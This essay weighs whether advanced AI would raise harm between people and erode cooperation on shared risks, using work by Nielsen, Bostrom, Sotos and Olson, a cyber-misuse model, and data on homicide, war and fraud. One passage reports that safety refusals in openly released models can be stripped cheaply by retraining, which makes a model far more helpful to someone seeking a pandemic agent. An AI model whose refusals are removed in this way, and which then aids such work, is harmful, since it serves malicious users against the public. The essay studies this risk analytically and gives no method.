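# Would advanced AI increase the harm people do to one another and weaken cooperation on shared risks?

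## What exactly is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming and research. The most capable systems are general tools, so the same one can help a chemist with a drug or a fraudster with a letter. The claim here concerns what people would do with systems that work as intended, whereas much of the debate about AI's dangers concerns systems that act against their developers' wishes. The argument is that powerful AI gives more capability to malicious actors, meaning people or groups that intend to harm others. It also says that AI strengthens short-term incentives, meaning rewards for acting now that leave out costs falling later or on someone else, which makes it harder for countries and companies to act together on climate change, pandemics and AI itself.

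Making AI obedient would not answer this argument. Nielsen (2024) writes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that an extraordinarily powerful system could cause great damage while doing exactly what its operator wanted, if the operator were someone like Vladimir Putin or a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the doomsday cult that in the 1980s and 1990s sought weapons to kill nearly all humans. He thinks the most important factor is how much power the system confers, whoever holds it.

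### Two claims

The harm claim is that AI raises the rate at which people harm one another. The cooperation claim is that AI lowers people's ability to act jointly on shared risks, meaning dangers that threaten many countries or everyone and that no single party can remove. Both claims compare a world with advanced AI to the same world without it. They are hard to test mainly because nobody can observe that second world.

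AI could increase the harm people do to one another without weakening cooperation on shared risks, or the reverse, so a wave of online fraud would not by itself show that global cooperation is collapsing. AI might make fraud and sabotage much easier, for example, and governments alarmed by the damage might agree on joint policing within a couple of years. Harm and cooperation would then both have increased. Or better software and faster detective work might reduce crime everywhere, while the same governments, each hoping to lead in a lucrative technology, abandon their promises on emissions. People would then face less crime but more danger from climate change.

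The two claims are linked in one important way, because controlling a dangerous capability requires cooperation. If nine developers refuse to help users make a pathogen and a tenth does not, a determined user will go to the tenth, and the restraint of the nine adds little safety compared with what they gave up. The failure to cooperate would then increase harm. Harm also affects cooperation, but it is unclear whether it weakens or strengthens it. Attacks might destroy the trust that agreements need, or might frighten governments into making them.

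### What "rate of harm" leaves open

Whether the rate of harm has risen depends on whether one counts incidents or adds up their severity. Suppose a country has 1,000 frauds in a year, each costing the victim £1,000. A year later, with AI in wide use, it has 3,000 frauds costing £200 each. Incidents have tripled, but total losses have fallen from £1 million to £600,000. The answer also depends on whether one uses totals or figures per head. If assaults grow by 5 per cent while the population grows by 10 per cent, hospitals treat more victims, but the average resident is a little safer. Severity per head is usually the better measure of whether life has become more dangerous, though a police force planning its budget has good reason to prefer the total.

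People are divided more by the choice between ordinary years and rare catastrophes than by either of these. Nielsen's harm claim concerns catastrophes. He argues that as understanding of the world deepens, ordinary individuals and small groups can do more, for good and ill. Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people, which was terrible but did not threaten humanity. Nielsen asks how much more a single person could do with later technology, and whether anyone will ever discover what he calls a recipe for ruin, a simple, cheap set of instructions that would let a small group with typical education and resources do catastrophic damage. He thinks people will probably find such recipes under existing institutions, and that AI far beyond human ability would speed their discovery. He also grants that none is known today, and he offers his forecast as an opinion, without a detailed argument.

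Ordinary statistics are nearly useless for testing a claim that AI makes rare, very deadly attacks more likely. Suppose that each year carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. If AI doubles the chance, the expected toll also doubles, but the probability of getting through ten years without such an attack falls only from about 99 per cent to about 98 per cent. A decade without an attack therefore can't settle a disagreement about whether the world became more dangerous.

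Counts of "AI-assisted harm" can also mislead, because the phrase usually means harm in which the offender used AI. Such counts would rise even if AI had no effect on the amount of harm, because offenders adopt common tools like everybody else. If a fraudster who used to type his own letters now has a chatbot type them, the same crime is counted as AI-assisted. Suppose a country would have had 100 frauds without AI and has 90 with it, 60 of them AI-assisted. AI-assisted fraud has risen from zero to 60, but AI has on balance prevented ten frauds. Counts can miss harm that AI contributed to as well, since an offender may use AI to plan a crime and leave no trace of it. A rise in total harm doesn't settle the matter either, because a recession, a war or a change in how police record offences can produce one. Testing the harm claim requires comparing the harm that occurred with the harm that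 would have occurred without AI, and that difference always has to be estimated.

### Uplift and the offence–defence balance

Uplift is how much more someone can do with AI than with the other tools available to them. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock gives no uplift to a person who could find the same explanation in a library in five minutes. Uplift also differs between people. If a novice's chance of completing some dangerous task rises from 2 per cent with textbooks and a search engine to 6 per cent with AI, the uplift is four percentage points, or a threefold increase. An expert whose chance rises from 60 to 64 per cent gains the same four points, but the relative increase is only about 7 per cent. Whether the novice's or the expert's uplift matters more depends on how many novices and how many experts want to do the task. Uplift is also only a change in ability, and most people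 who gain the ability to hurt others never use it.

The offence–defence balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. Suppose an attack costs £1,000 to mount and £10,000 to prevent, and AI then halves the attacker's cost and cuts the defender's by three quarters, to £500 and £2,500. Attackers can now do more with the same money, but the balance has moved towards defence, because preventing an attack costs five times as much as mounting one, down from ten times. So evidence that AI helps malicious actors, however well measured, cannot establish the harm claim by itself. The extreme case is a weapon that no amount of spending can stop. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada put the atomic bomb in this category. Their joint statement, preserved in the British parliamentary record, Hansard (1945), described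 means of destruction against which there could be "no adequate military defence".

### Public goods and free riders

A public good, such as an early-warning network for new diseases, benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Suppose ten countries can each pay £6 million towards such a network, and each payment improves it by an amount worth £1 million to every one of the ten, including the payer. If all ten pay, each comes out £4 million ahead. If none pays, each gets nothing. But a country that keeps its money while the other nine pay gains £9 million, and a country that pays alone loses £5 million. Each country is therefore £5 million better off not paying, whatever the others do.

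Free riding is enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that if nobody contributes, there is no benefit to enjoy and so no free riding, even though the same incentive not to contribute caused the failure. A lack of visible free riders is therefore not evidence that people are cooperating.

If each of *n* countries can make a contribution that costs it *c* and gives every country a benefit *b*, the trap exists whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*. AI could change any of these quantities, but the cooperation claim depends mostly on *c*. If the money and engineers that a country would give to the network could earn more in a race to build AI, the true cost of contributing might rise from £6 million to £8 million. Each country would then lose £7 million by contributing, and its gain from universal cooperation would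 shrink from £4 million to £2 million. (Competition in which anyone who holds back loses ground, so that all continue towards a result that none wants, is called a multipolar trap.) If AI instead made disease detection so cheap that a contribution cost £900,000, every country would contribute for its own sake and the trap would disappear. Whether the cooperation claim is right therefore depends mostly on which of these effects on cost is larger.

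The disease network is an example of a collective action problem. In such a problem, either each party does best by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it, or the parties fail to settle on the outcome that is best for all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits the term to conflicts of interest. It classes failures caused by missing information as coordination problems, such as when two friends trying to meet go to different cathedrals. The wider definition suits shared risks, where governments often face both problems at once.

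Whether climate change is a collective action problem depends on who the parties are. For nations that persist over centuries, according to the encyclopedia, it is a free rider problem, because all of them will end up worse off than if all had cut emissions. For living individuals it is not a collective action problem, because people who are old and rich today leave most of the damage to the young and to the future poor, and would gain nothing for themselves by joint restraint. A stronger short-term incentive does harm most easily in cases like this, where the people who bear the damage have no say in the decision.

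### An older argument

The philosopher Bertrand Russell connected both claims in a speech to the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima. According to Hansard (1945), he took it as certain that the atomic bomb would quickly become much more destructive and much cheaper to produce. He dismissed "paper prohibitions" on making or using it because nobody could enforce them, and a state seriously thinking of war would face a greater penalty for obeying than for cheating. He proposed first creating the will for international control, and then a single international body strong enough to fight a great power and alone in possession of the weapon. He told the Lords that civilised mankind would come to an end unless war did. The encyclopedia of the online forum LessWrong lists the speech as an early expression of the vulnerable world hypothesis, Nick Bostrom's claim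 that at some level of technology civilisation is almost certain to be devastated unless policing and global governance become much stronger.

Eight decades later, neither of the two outcomes Russell described has happened. This is evidence against his claim that they were the only two possible, but much weaker evidence against his reasoning about incentives, because the states that built bombs after 1945 did so for roughly the reasons he gave.

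Ten years after Russell, the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, generalized the argument in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). He argued that industrial technology had been tolerably safe because new territory and larger political units absorbed the tensions it caused. But faster machines widened the area that each decision affected, while habit and human reaction times still limited how fast people could decide. Eventually that area was the whole earth, and the world had become "undersized and underorganized". In war, a minor invention could now be decisive before the other side could devise a countermeasure. The closing passage, which Nielsen quotes at length, argues that banning harmful inventions would not work because useful and harmful techniques are too closely connected to separate. Von Neumann was less gloomy than Russell. He expected no cure, only a long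 run of small correct decisions, but he thought that humanity had a record of coming through such tests.

Neither man explained why people who agree about a danger would fail to act on it, but the economist Mancur Olson did in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not contribute to a common goal unless somebody coerces them or rewards each of them separately for contributing, even when they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Most social scientists had assumed that groups pursue their common interests because individuals pursue theirs. Members of small groups may contribute voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for the group, and the largest members tend to carry more than their share. David Hume had made the same point in the eighteenth century, remarking that two neighbours can agree to drain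 a meadow but a thousand cannot. It therefore matters whether cooperation on AI risks requires a bargain among a handful of governments or restraint by millions of users, since the bargain would be much easier to achieve.

People who share a resource can sometimes protect it by making their own rules, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented. Many readers of the ecologist Garrett Hardin had concluded that only the state could save a commons. His 1968 example, the best-known illustration of the pessimistic view, was a pasture open to all on which each herder gains by adding animals until the grass is gone. Among 44 groups of inshore fishers whose records Ostrom's colleagues compared, 33 had worked out their own rules about who could fish where and how. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. Lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, monitors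 who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences. These proportions do not transfer to the atmosphere or to AI, because the resources were local and published case studies are not a random sample, but the conditions that helped or hindered cooperation may. Ostrom found that Hardin's prediction did hold where people were strangers who could not communicate effectively, and in laboratory versions of the commons, letting participants talk was enough to reduce overuse. One useful question is therefore whether AI makes governments and companies more like isolated strangers or gives them better means to talk and to monitor one another.

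### What would count as evidence

For the harm claim in ordinary years, the best evidence would be that total harm rose more steeply where offenders gained access to AI than where they did not, after correcting for population and changes in reporting. Researchers can also measure uplift directly by giving some volunteers an AI system and others the usual tools, then comparing what they manage to do. A large difference would show that one part of causing harm has become easier, but not that anybody with a motive will use AI this way or that defenders will fail. The claim would be weaker if total harm stayed flat or fell while the AI-assisted share rose, or if defenders' costs fell faster than attackers'.

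Judging the risk of catastrophe requires indirect evidence, such as how much AI helps people with the most dangerous tasks, which plots nearly succeeded, and how strong the defences are. Anyone who bases the harm claim on catastrophes should say in advance which findings would lower their estimate, because otherwise any decade, quiet or terrible, will seem to confirm it.

Nearly all the evidence also comes from systems weaker than those the argument is about. It applies to more advanced systems only if there is reason to think that the effect grows with capability and that defensive tools do not improve as fast.

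The cooperation claim most needs a baseline, because countries were already free riding on one another's climate efforts before AI chatbots existed. A failed summit supports the claim only if AI changed what the parties stood to gain or what they believed. Stronger support would come from experiments in which groups contribute less once AI joins them, or from governments and companies that abandon a demanding commitment because a rival in AI did not share it. Their explanations would need checking, since they could be using competition as an excuse. Groups that contribute as much as before would weigh against the claim, as would agreements that survive because AI made cheating easier to detect. A signature alone is weak evidence either way because, as Russell argued about paper prohibitions, an agreement is tested when one of the parties would gain by breaking it.

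## Would putting more capability in more hands lead to more harm?

Russell expected atomic bombs to become cheap, but he was thinking of states making them. The modern form of the harm claim is about what would happen if almost anyone could make such a weapon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided inventing one so far by luck, and they could not uninvent it if they did.

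Bostrom's main example is an alternative history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that it had required only a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to stay silent without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the secret gets out, people destroy many cities, and the authorities confiscate glass and batteries and perhaps execute anyone caught with them. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

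Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition describes a world like the present one, with three features. First, states cannot watch their populations closely enough to make it virtually impossible for someone to do what more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half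 in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could use that year to make a disease agent that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one such group would have to succeed.

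Some of the vulnerabilities he describes don't require anyone to want destruction. Two nuclear powers might each fear that whoever strikes second will lose everything, or billions of people might each do something slightly damaging because they benefit from it. Those cases bear on the claim about cooperation. The claim about harm depends on the apocalyptic residual and on how many of its members can obtain the means of destruction.

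### Why obedience does not help

Nielsen's "recipe for ruin" is a black ball of the easy-nukes kind, but he points out that whether something counts as one depends on the surroundings and on the order in which people invent things. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune, and long-range missiles would be less dangerous if an effective shield had been invented first. He calls a recipe "dominant" if it is extremely difficult to defend against no matter what else people have invented. The only protection against some dominant recipes may be to avoid the branch of science that leads to them.

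Because an obedient AI would also obey malicious users, developers train AI systems to refuse dangerous requests, with some success. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, argues that this will eventually fail. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks.) Armies and many of the people who publish models openly are unlikely to accept a system that withholds dangerous truths. Anyone who knows how to train a system to be cautious can use much the same methods to train one that is not. Users can also remove the refusals. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

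This is a good argument that refusals will eventually fail, but a weaker argument against having them. Bostrom notes that a destructive technology may at first require specialised equipment and training, and that closer screening of people who work in the relevant laboratories could noticeably reduce the risk during that period. Similarly, a safeguard that lasts two years is useful if someone uses that time to prepare.

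### The arithmetic of many hands

Suppose *N* people can cause a catastrophe, and each has the same chance *q* of intending and achieving one in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not is 1 − *q*. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

| People with the capability (*N*) | Yearly chance for each (*q*) | Expected number a year (*Nq*) | Chance of at least one in a year |
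|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 | about 63% |

The yearly risk depends almost entirely on the product *Nq*. When *Nq* is small, the risk is almost equal to it, so going from 10,000 capable people to a million raises the risk nearly a hundredfold, even if no individual becomes more dangerous. When *Nq* is well above one, catastrophe is close to certain. In the last row, each person is a tenth as dangerous as in the row above, but the risk is still 63 per cent. To keep the risk at 0.1 per cent while *N* grew to 100 million, *q* would have to fall to one in 100 billion.

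AI could raise *N* by helping people who lacked the skill. It could also raise *q* for people who already had some skill, because *q* includes the chance of succeeding.

The formula assumes that people act independently, but extremists copy one another. Bostrom expects that after one person had destroyed a city with a homemade bomb, the idea would be familiar everywhere. If *q* is right on average, copying leaves the expected number of catastrophes unchanged but bunches them together. Years without a catastrophe are then more likely than the formula predicts, and the other years have more catastrophes on average. Some plots also require several people, in which case *N* should count willing groups, which are much rarer than willing individuals.

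A larger problem is that nobody knows *q*. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it is one in a million and a 90 per cent chance that it is practically zero. The average is still one in ten million, but with 100 million capable people, the chance of a catastrophe in the first year is now about 10 per cent, compared with over 99.9 per cent in the table. This is because a catastrophe is almost certain if *q* is one in a million and very unlikely if it is practically zero. The near-certainty in the third row therefore holds only if we are already confident about how common the motive is.

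That confidence would be hard to reach, because the only direct evidence of how often people with the capability use it comes from people who already have it. By the statistical rule of three, a million of them would have to go 30 years without causing a catastrophe before anyone could be 95 per cent sure that *q* was below one in ten million.

The formula also uses the same *q* for newcomers as for the experts who already had the capability. Newcomers may well be less dangerous, because a person who badly wanted such a weapon could have trained for it already, so many of those who arrive when it becomes easy will have only an idle interest. But years of training also exclude people who are too disturbed or disorganised to finish, and easy tools would give them the capability too. Which effect is larger is unknown, but it matters less than it might seem, because newcomers add to the risk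 from experts. If 10,000 experts each have a *q* of one in ten million and a million novices each have a *q* of one in 100 million, adding the novices raises the yearly risk from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent. Harmless newcomers lower the average *q*, but they lower the total risk only if some of them use what they have learned to stop the others.

### How long would a civilisation last?

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applied the same formula to whole civilisations. Sotos, a physician, wanted to estimate how long a civilisation capable of signalling between the stars keeps signalling, which astronomers must know to work out how many such civilisations exist. The chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *q*)^(*Ny*). When *q* is small, the median civilisation lasts about 0.7/(*Nq*) years, and the average lifetime is below 1/(*Nq*).

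For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *N* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Bomb designs are comparatively well known, but he counts only people who can both obtain the weapons and deliver them on a sufficient scale. For biotechnology, he based his estimate on people who publish scientific papers. PubMed, the index of medical research, listed about 585,000 papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, with some 1.56 million different author names, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. If a new technique let 10,000 such people end civilisation, and each had a yearly chance (*q*) of one in ten million of doing so, the risk would reach 1 per cent in ten years and 50 per cent in about 700. With a million people, *q* would have to be about one in a billion to keep the ten-year risk at 1 per cent, and Sotos thinks human nature may not allow a chance that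 low.

The PubMed figures are weak evidence for *N*. Sotos grants that far fewer people actually engineer organisms, and nobody has yet described the technique. His count shows how many people might be able to follow such a discovery, but not whether anybody will make one.

His treatment of growth is more useful for thinking about AI. If *N* grows by 1 per cent a year, a civilisation's median life falls from 600 years to about 190. By the same formula, growth of 20 per cent a year would cut it to about 24 years. How quickly a tool spreads a skill can therefore matter more than how many people have the skill today.

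The results also depend heavily on how much damage a single attack can do, since Sotos assumes that the first one always ends civilisation. An earlier model he describes gave each of ten billion people a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half of humanity. Extinction, defined as fewer than 4,000 survivors, took 8,000 years on average in that model. With the same starting numbers, Sotos's assumption gives civilisation an even chance of lasting six hours. The results differ so much because, in the earlier model, attacks would start at about a thousand a year, but each would roughly halve the population and therefore the number of possible attackers. After 15 attacks, only about 300,000 people would be left, and they would launch about one attack every 30 years. So the population is presumably small for most of the 8,000 years, though the model also allows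 it to grow by 2 per cent a year between attacks.

### Separating attackers, attempts, success and damage

A single number that combines people's intention to cause harm with their success in causing it hides how AI would change either. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) separates the two for nine kinds of computer crime, sabotage and espionage. It estimates yearly losses by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Increases in these factors compound. If AI brought 50 per cent more attackers, 20 per cent more attempts by each, a success rate 30 per cent higher and 10 per cent more damage per success, losses would be about 2.6 times as high.

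The figures for a world without AI came from reports by police, government agencies and security companies, and from past cases, most of them from the two or three years before attackers widely used AI. The estimates of uplift rest on much weaker evidence. The researchers asked what an attacker could do with an AI able to solve particular problems from two standard tests of hacking skill. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) aimed at small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and one human specialist looked over its answers for implausible values.

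Estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of October 2025. The largest rise was in phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages) by amateurs. No single factor explained the rise across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

The number of attacks fell in one scenario, espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools could mislead these skilled operators and slow them down. This may be true, but Murray and colleagues suspect the fall is partly an artefact. The baseline estimates covered wide, lopsided ranges, and the language model often replaced them with narrower, more even ones. For example, if the baseline gives a 90 per cent chance of 10 attacks a year and a 10 per cent chance of 110, the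 average is 20. An estimator who ignores the rare case and answers 10 halves the average without believing that AI makes attacks less common.

The totals could be too high or too low. In the ransomware scenario, where both kinds of expert gave estimates, the human experts expected a much larger increase in losses, sometimes more than ten times as large, so the other eight results may be too low. But the researchers left out defenders' reactions and assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and both choices push the estimates up. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

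Most of the nine scenarios concern crime for money, where the harm claim does not depend on a rare motive, because many people would steal if it were easier and safer. The main limits on crime are effort, skill and the risk of getting caught, so a tool that reduces the effort should lead to more attempts unless defences also improve.

### How many people want a catastrophe?

Mass killing is different because very few people want it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and that no penalty would deter them, but he offers no data for the figure. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If a tenth of them had the means and succeeded each year, *q* would be the one in ten million used above.

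The risk depends on how many of these people also have the capability. If one person in a million has the motive, the expected number among Sotos's 180,000 frequent authors is 0.18, so probably none of them has it. Among 100 million people, the expected number is 100. The rarity of the motive is therefore good protection only while the capability is also rare.

Nielsen replies to the sceptics that more individuals and groups have wanted to bring about the end of the world than people assume. He adds that mental illness often plays a part and that most of them were not very competent. Their incompetence supports the objection that intent and skill have rarely coincided so far, but it also explains why AI worries him, since AI could supply the skill they lacked. A related reply is that a person can cause a catastrophe without wanting one. Many people want power over others, and Bostrom includes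 extortion and revenge among the motives for using a bomb that is easy to make.

One alternative to restricting the technology is to reduce the number of people with such motives, the "apocalyptic residual", but Bostrom argues that halving it would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, so nobody knows whether it would take one willing person, a thousand or a million to devastate civilisation. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between the residual's old size and its new one, and a factor of two is a small part of a range that spans several factors of ten. This reasoning depends on his assumption that the number needed is about equally likely to fall within each factor of ten. Someone with good reason to expect about 0.1 catastrophes a year would find that halving the residual nearly halved the risk.

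### Skill, materials and Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of these arguments because it had the motive, the money and many educated members. By Nielsen's account, the cult began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated Japanese in their twenties and thirties, some with real scientific expertise. It predicted a nuclear war that only its members would survive. After it failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders set out to cause the catastrophe themselves. They started chemical, biological and missile programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. The historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's several chemical and biological attacks killed dozens and affected thousands.

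The cult killed dozens of people when four million deaths were possible, which is the strongest evidence that intent and material are not enough to cause a catastrophe. An attacker must also deliver the weapon, and much of the skill involved is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot easily write it down. If a well-funded organisation with scientists could not manage this over several years, a lone novice with a chatbot seems unlikely to do better. But this is only one case, and the cult had no AI. How much AI would help a future attacker depends on whether the cult failed because it lacked knowledge, which AI could supply, or practice and equipment, which AI could not. Experiments with novices in real laboratories can test part of this.

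Nuclear weapons suggest that materials can matter more than knowledge. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, believed that a very simple bomb was possible, and after he said so in print, at least two people worked out plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because plutonium and enriched uranium are so hard to get. An AI that explained bomb design perfectly would give little help to a person who had neither material. Computer crime has almost no such obstacle, since the attacker needs only a computer and a connection. Biology lies in between, because an infectious agent copies itself, so an attacker would not need much of it, but somebody still has to produce it and release it effectively.

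Nielsen accepts that the best answer to his scenario is controls on laboratory equipment, screening of orders for genetic material, and police work. He also accepts that dealing with problems as they arise has worked for the great majority of inventions. He expects this approach to keep working in the short term, but doubts it will work for systems much more capable than today's. Those systems could run experiments and act in the physical world, so even hands-on skill would no longer have to come from a person.

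### Has anybody seen the trend?

The economist Robin Hanson admires Bostrom's work but doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with any of guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes, though warnings of such a trend are common. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who used an index of how deadly weapons are and found no strong trend in the damage done by small groups. The deadliness of weapons rose ever faster until the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon was about as deadly per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

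This is a serious problem for the claim that technology has already been putting mass destruction into private hands. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, which concerns a level of technology that people may not have reached. The record of harm would have looked just as reassuring the day before someone discovered a bomb that was easy to make. Nielsen makes a similar point about Hiroshima. Someone who had never heard of nuclear weapons would think it impossible to destroy a city by bringing together two lumps of inert material, each small enough to carry, in the right way.

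He also gives reasons why the evidence that sceptics ask for may never appear. If a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it does not require superhuman intelligence. A convincing argument would prompt people to prevent the disaster. People who know of a plausible route have good reason to keep it to themselves. These points explain why the evidence is thin, but they do not replace it. The evidence would be just as thin if the alarm were false, so these points should make both sides less confident.

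Hanson also fears that policy built on very unlikely, extreme scenarios will go wrong, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every extreme scenario in which more government power saves the world, somebody can describe another in which that power ruins it, and he sees no good way to weigh one against the other. Bostrom says he writes almost nothing about the possible harms of stronger policing and global governance because they are already well known. Hanson answers that anyone looking for new benefits of such power should also look for new dangers. This applies most to constant surveillance of everyone, which Bostrom thinks the worst black balls would require.

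## Has AI increased harm between people so far?

Hanson wanted a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, but nobody has produced one for AI. The available data are counts of killing, fraud and abuse, and the broadest counts conflict on whether people are harming one another more.

### Fewer murders, more wars

The global homicide rate fell 14 per cent between 2015 and 2024, from 5.9 to 5.1 victims per 100,000 people, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions*. The rate fell half as fast for women as for men. It fell in most regions, but rose sharply after 2020 in some small island states, including Haiti.

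War has become more common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people in 2025, the second-deadliest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The war between Russia and Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700. Conflicts between non-state groups, such as Mexican drug cartels, killed about 14,500 people, the fewest since 2013.

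The largest change was in what UCDP calls one-sided violence. The *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines this as armed force that a government or a formally organised group uses against civilians, killing at least 25 of them in a year. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports that deaths from one-sided violence rose from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025 and attributes the increase to Sudan. But the UN Statistics Division reports that civilian deaths in conflict fell by 23 per cent over the same period, from 48,011 to 37,163.

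The UN's total is about half the size of UCDP's, although its broader definition should make it larger. The UN tries to count every civilian killed in a conflict, whereas UCDP puts civilians who die in crossfire or bombardment in a separate category, battle-related deaths. Some of the gap arises because the UN covers only 20 conflicts. Most of it probably comes from the standard of evidence in one place, the Sudanese city of El Fasher, which the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces captured in October 2025.

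The UN counts deaths that its staff can document, and *Protection of civilians in armed conflict* (2026), the Secretary-General's yearly report, describes the figures as a minimum. The UN's human rights office counted at least 11,300 civilians killed across Sudan in 2025 (UN News, 2026). In El Fasher, it documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days of the assault and warned that the overall toll of the offensive, which lasted for weeks, was "undoubtedly significantly higher" (UN Geneva, 2026). UCDP instead adds up the most reliable estimate for each event, including estimates that nobody has confirmed victim by victim. When it cannot tell which of two reports is more reliable, it normally uses the lower one. Some estimates for El Fasher are very high. The Washington Examiner's *Investigators say El Fasher massacre death toll comparable to that of entire* reports that an academic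 told British MPs in a private briefing that 60,000 deaths in three weeks was a low estimate.

UCDP's count of deaths from one-sided violence rose by 62,300. If nearly all of that increase was in Sudan, UCDP's figure for the country is about 50,000 higher than the UN's. The UN's worldwide count of civilian deaths fell by 10,848, so if even a quarter of those 50,000 deaths happened and the UN could not document them, civilian deaths rose in 2025. The UN also could not establish whether another 13,165 victims were civilians.

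The 2024 baseline is also doubtful. The UN's figure for that year includes deaths from Syrian records that became accessible after the change of government, and many of those people probably died in earlier years. The Secretary-General's report a year earlier gave just over 36,000 civilian deaths for 2024, across 14 conflicts. Recorded deaths did fall in more than half of the conflicts the UN covers, with marked declines in Lebanon and Syria. The most likely explanation is that most wars became less deadly for civilians while one massacre pushed up the world total.

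None of this evidence separates the effect of AI from other causes. Pettersson, who leads the UCDP project, says in Arizona Public Radio's *Global violence reaches record levels due to war and attacks on civilians* (2026) that the data do not really allow her team to identify causes. In El Fasher, fighters carried out summary executions and opened fire on crowds, as militias have done for generations. The Secretary-General's report says that AI and drones changed battlefields in ways that increased the risk to civilians, but these counts don't distinguish air-strike deaths in which software helped choose the target from those in which it didn't.

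Seven of the nine years of decline in the homicide rate came before most people had used an AI chatbot. ChatGPT, the first widely used one, appeared in November 2022. The published figures are also too coarse to show small effects. A rate of 5.1 per 100,000 means roughly 400,000 murders a year, and rounding the rate to one decimal place can hide about 4,000 of them. AI could have caused or prevented several thousand murders in 2024 without anyone being able to see it in the rate.

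### What victims of fraud report

One would expect AI's effects to appear first in fraud, because fraud consists largely of writing and talking to people. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and is the first of these reports to count AI-related complaints separately. Of 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, 22,364 (about 2.2 per cent) contained AI-related information. These complainants lost $893 million, about 4.3 per cent of the $20.877 billion lost in total.

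Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion from $16.6 billion in 2024. Recorded AI fraud would explain $893 million of that rise, or about a fifth, if none of it would have happened without AI and there had been none in 2024. But criminals were already using AI in 2024, and some would have defrauded the same people without it, so the recorded cases must have contributed less than that.

Losses were also rising fast before criminals had chatbots.

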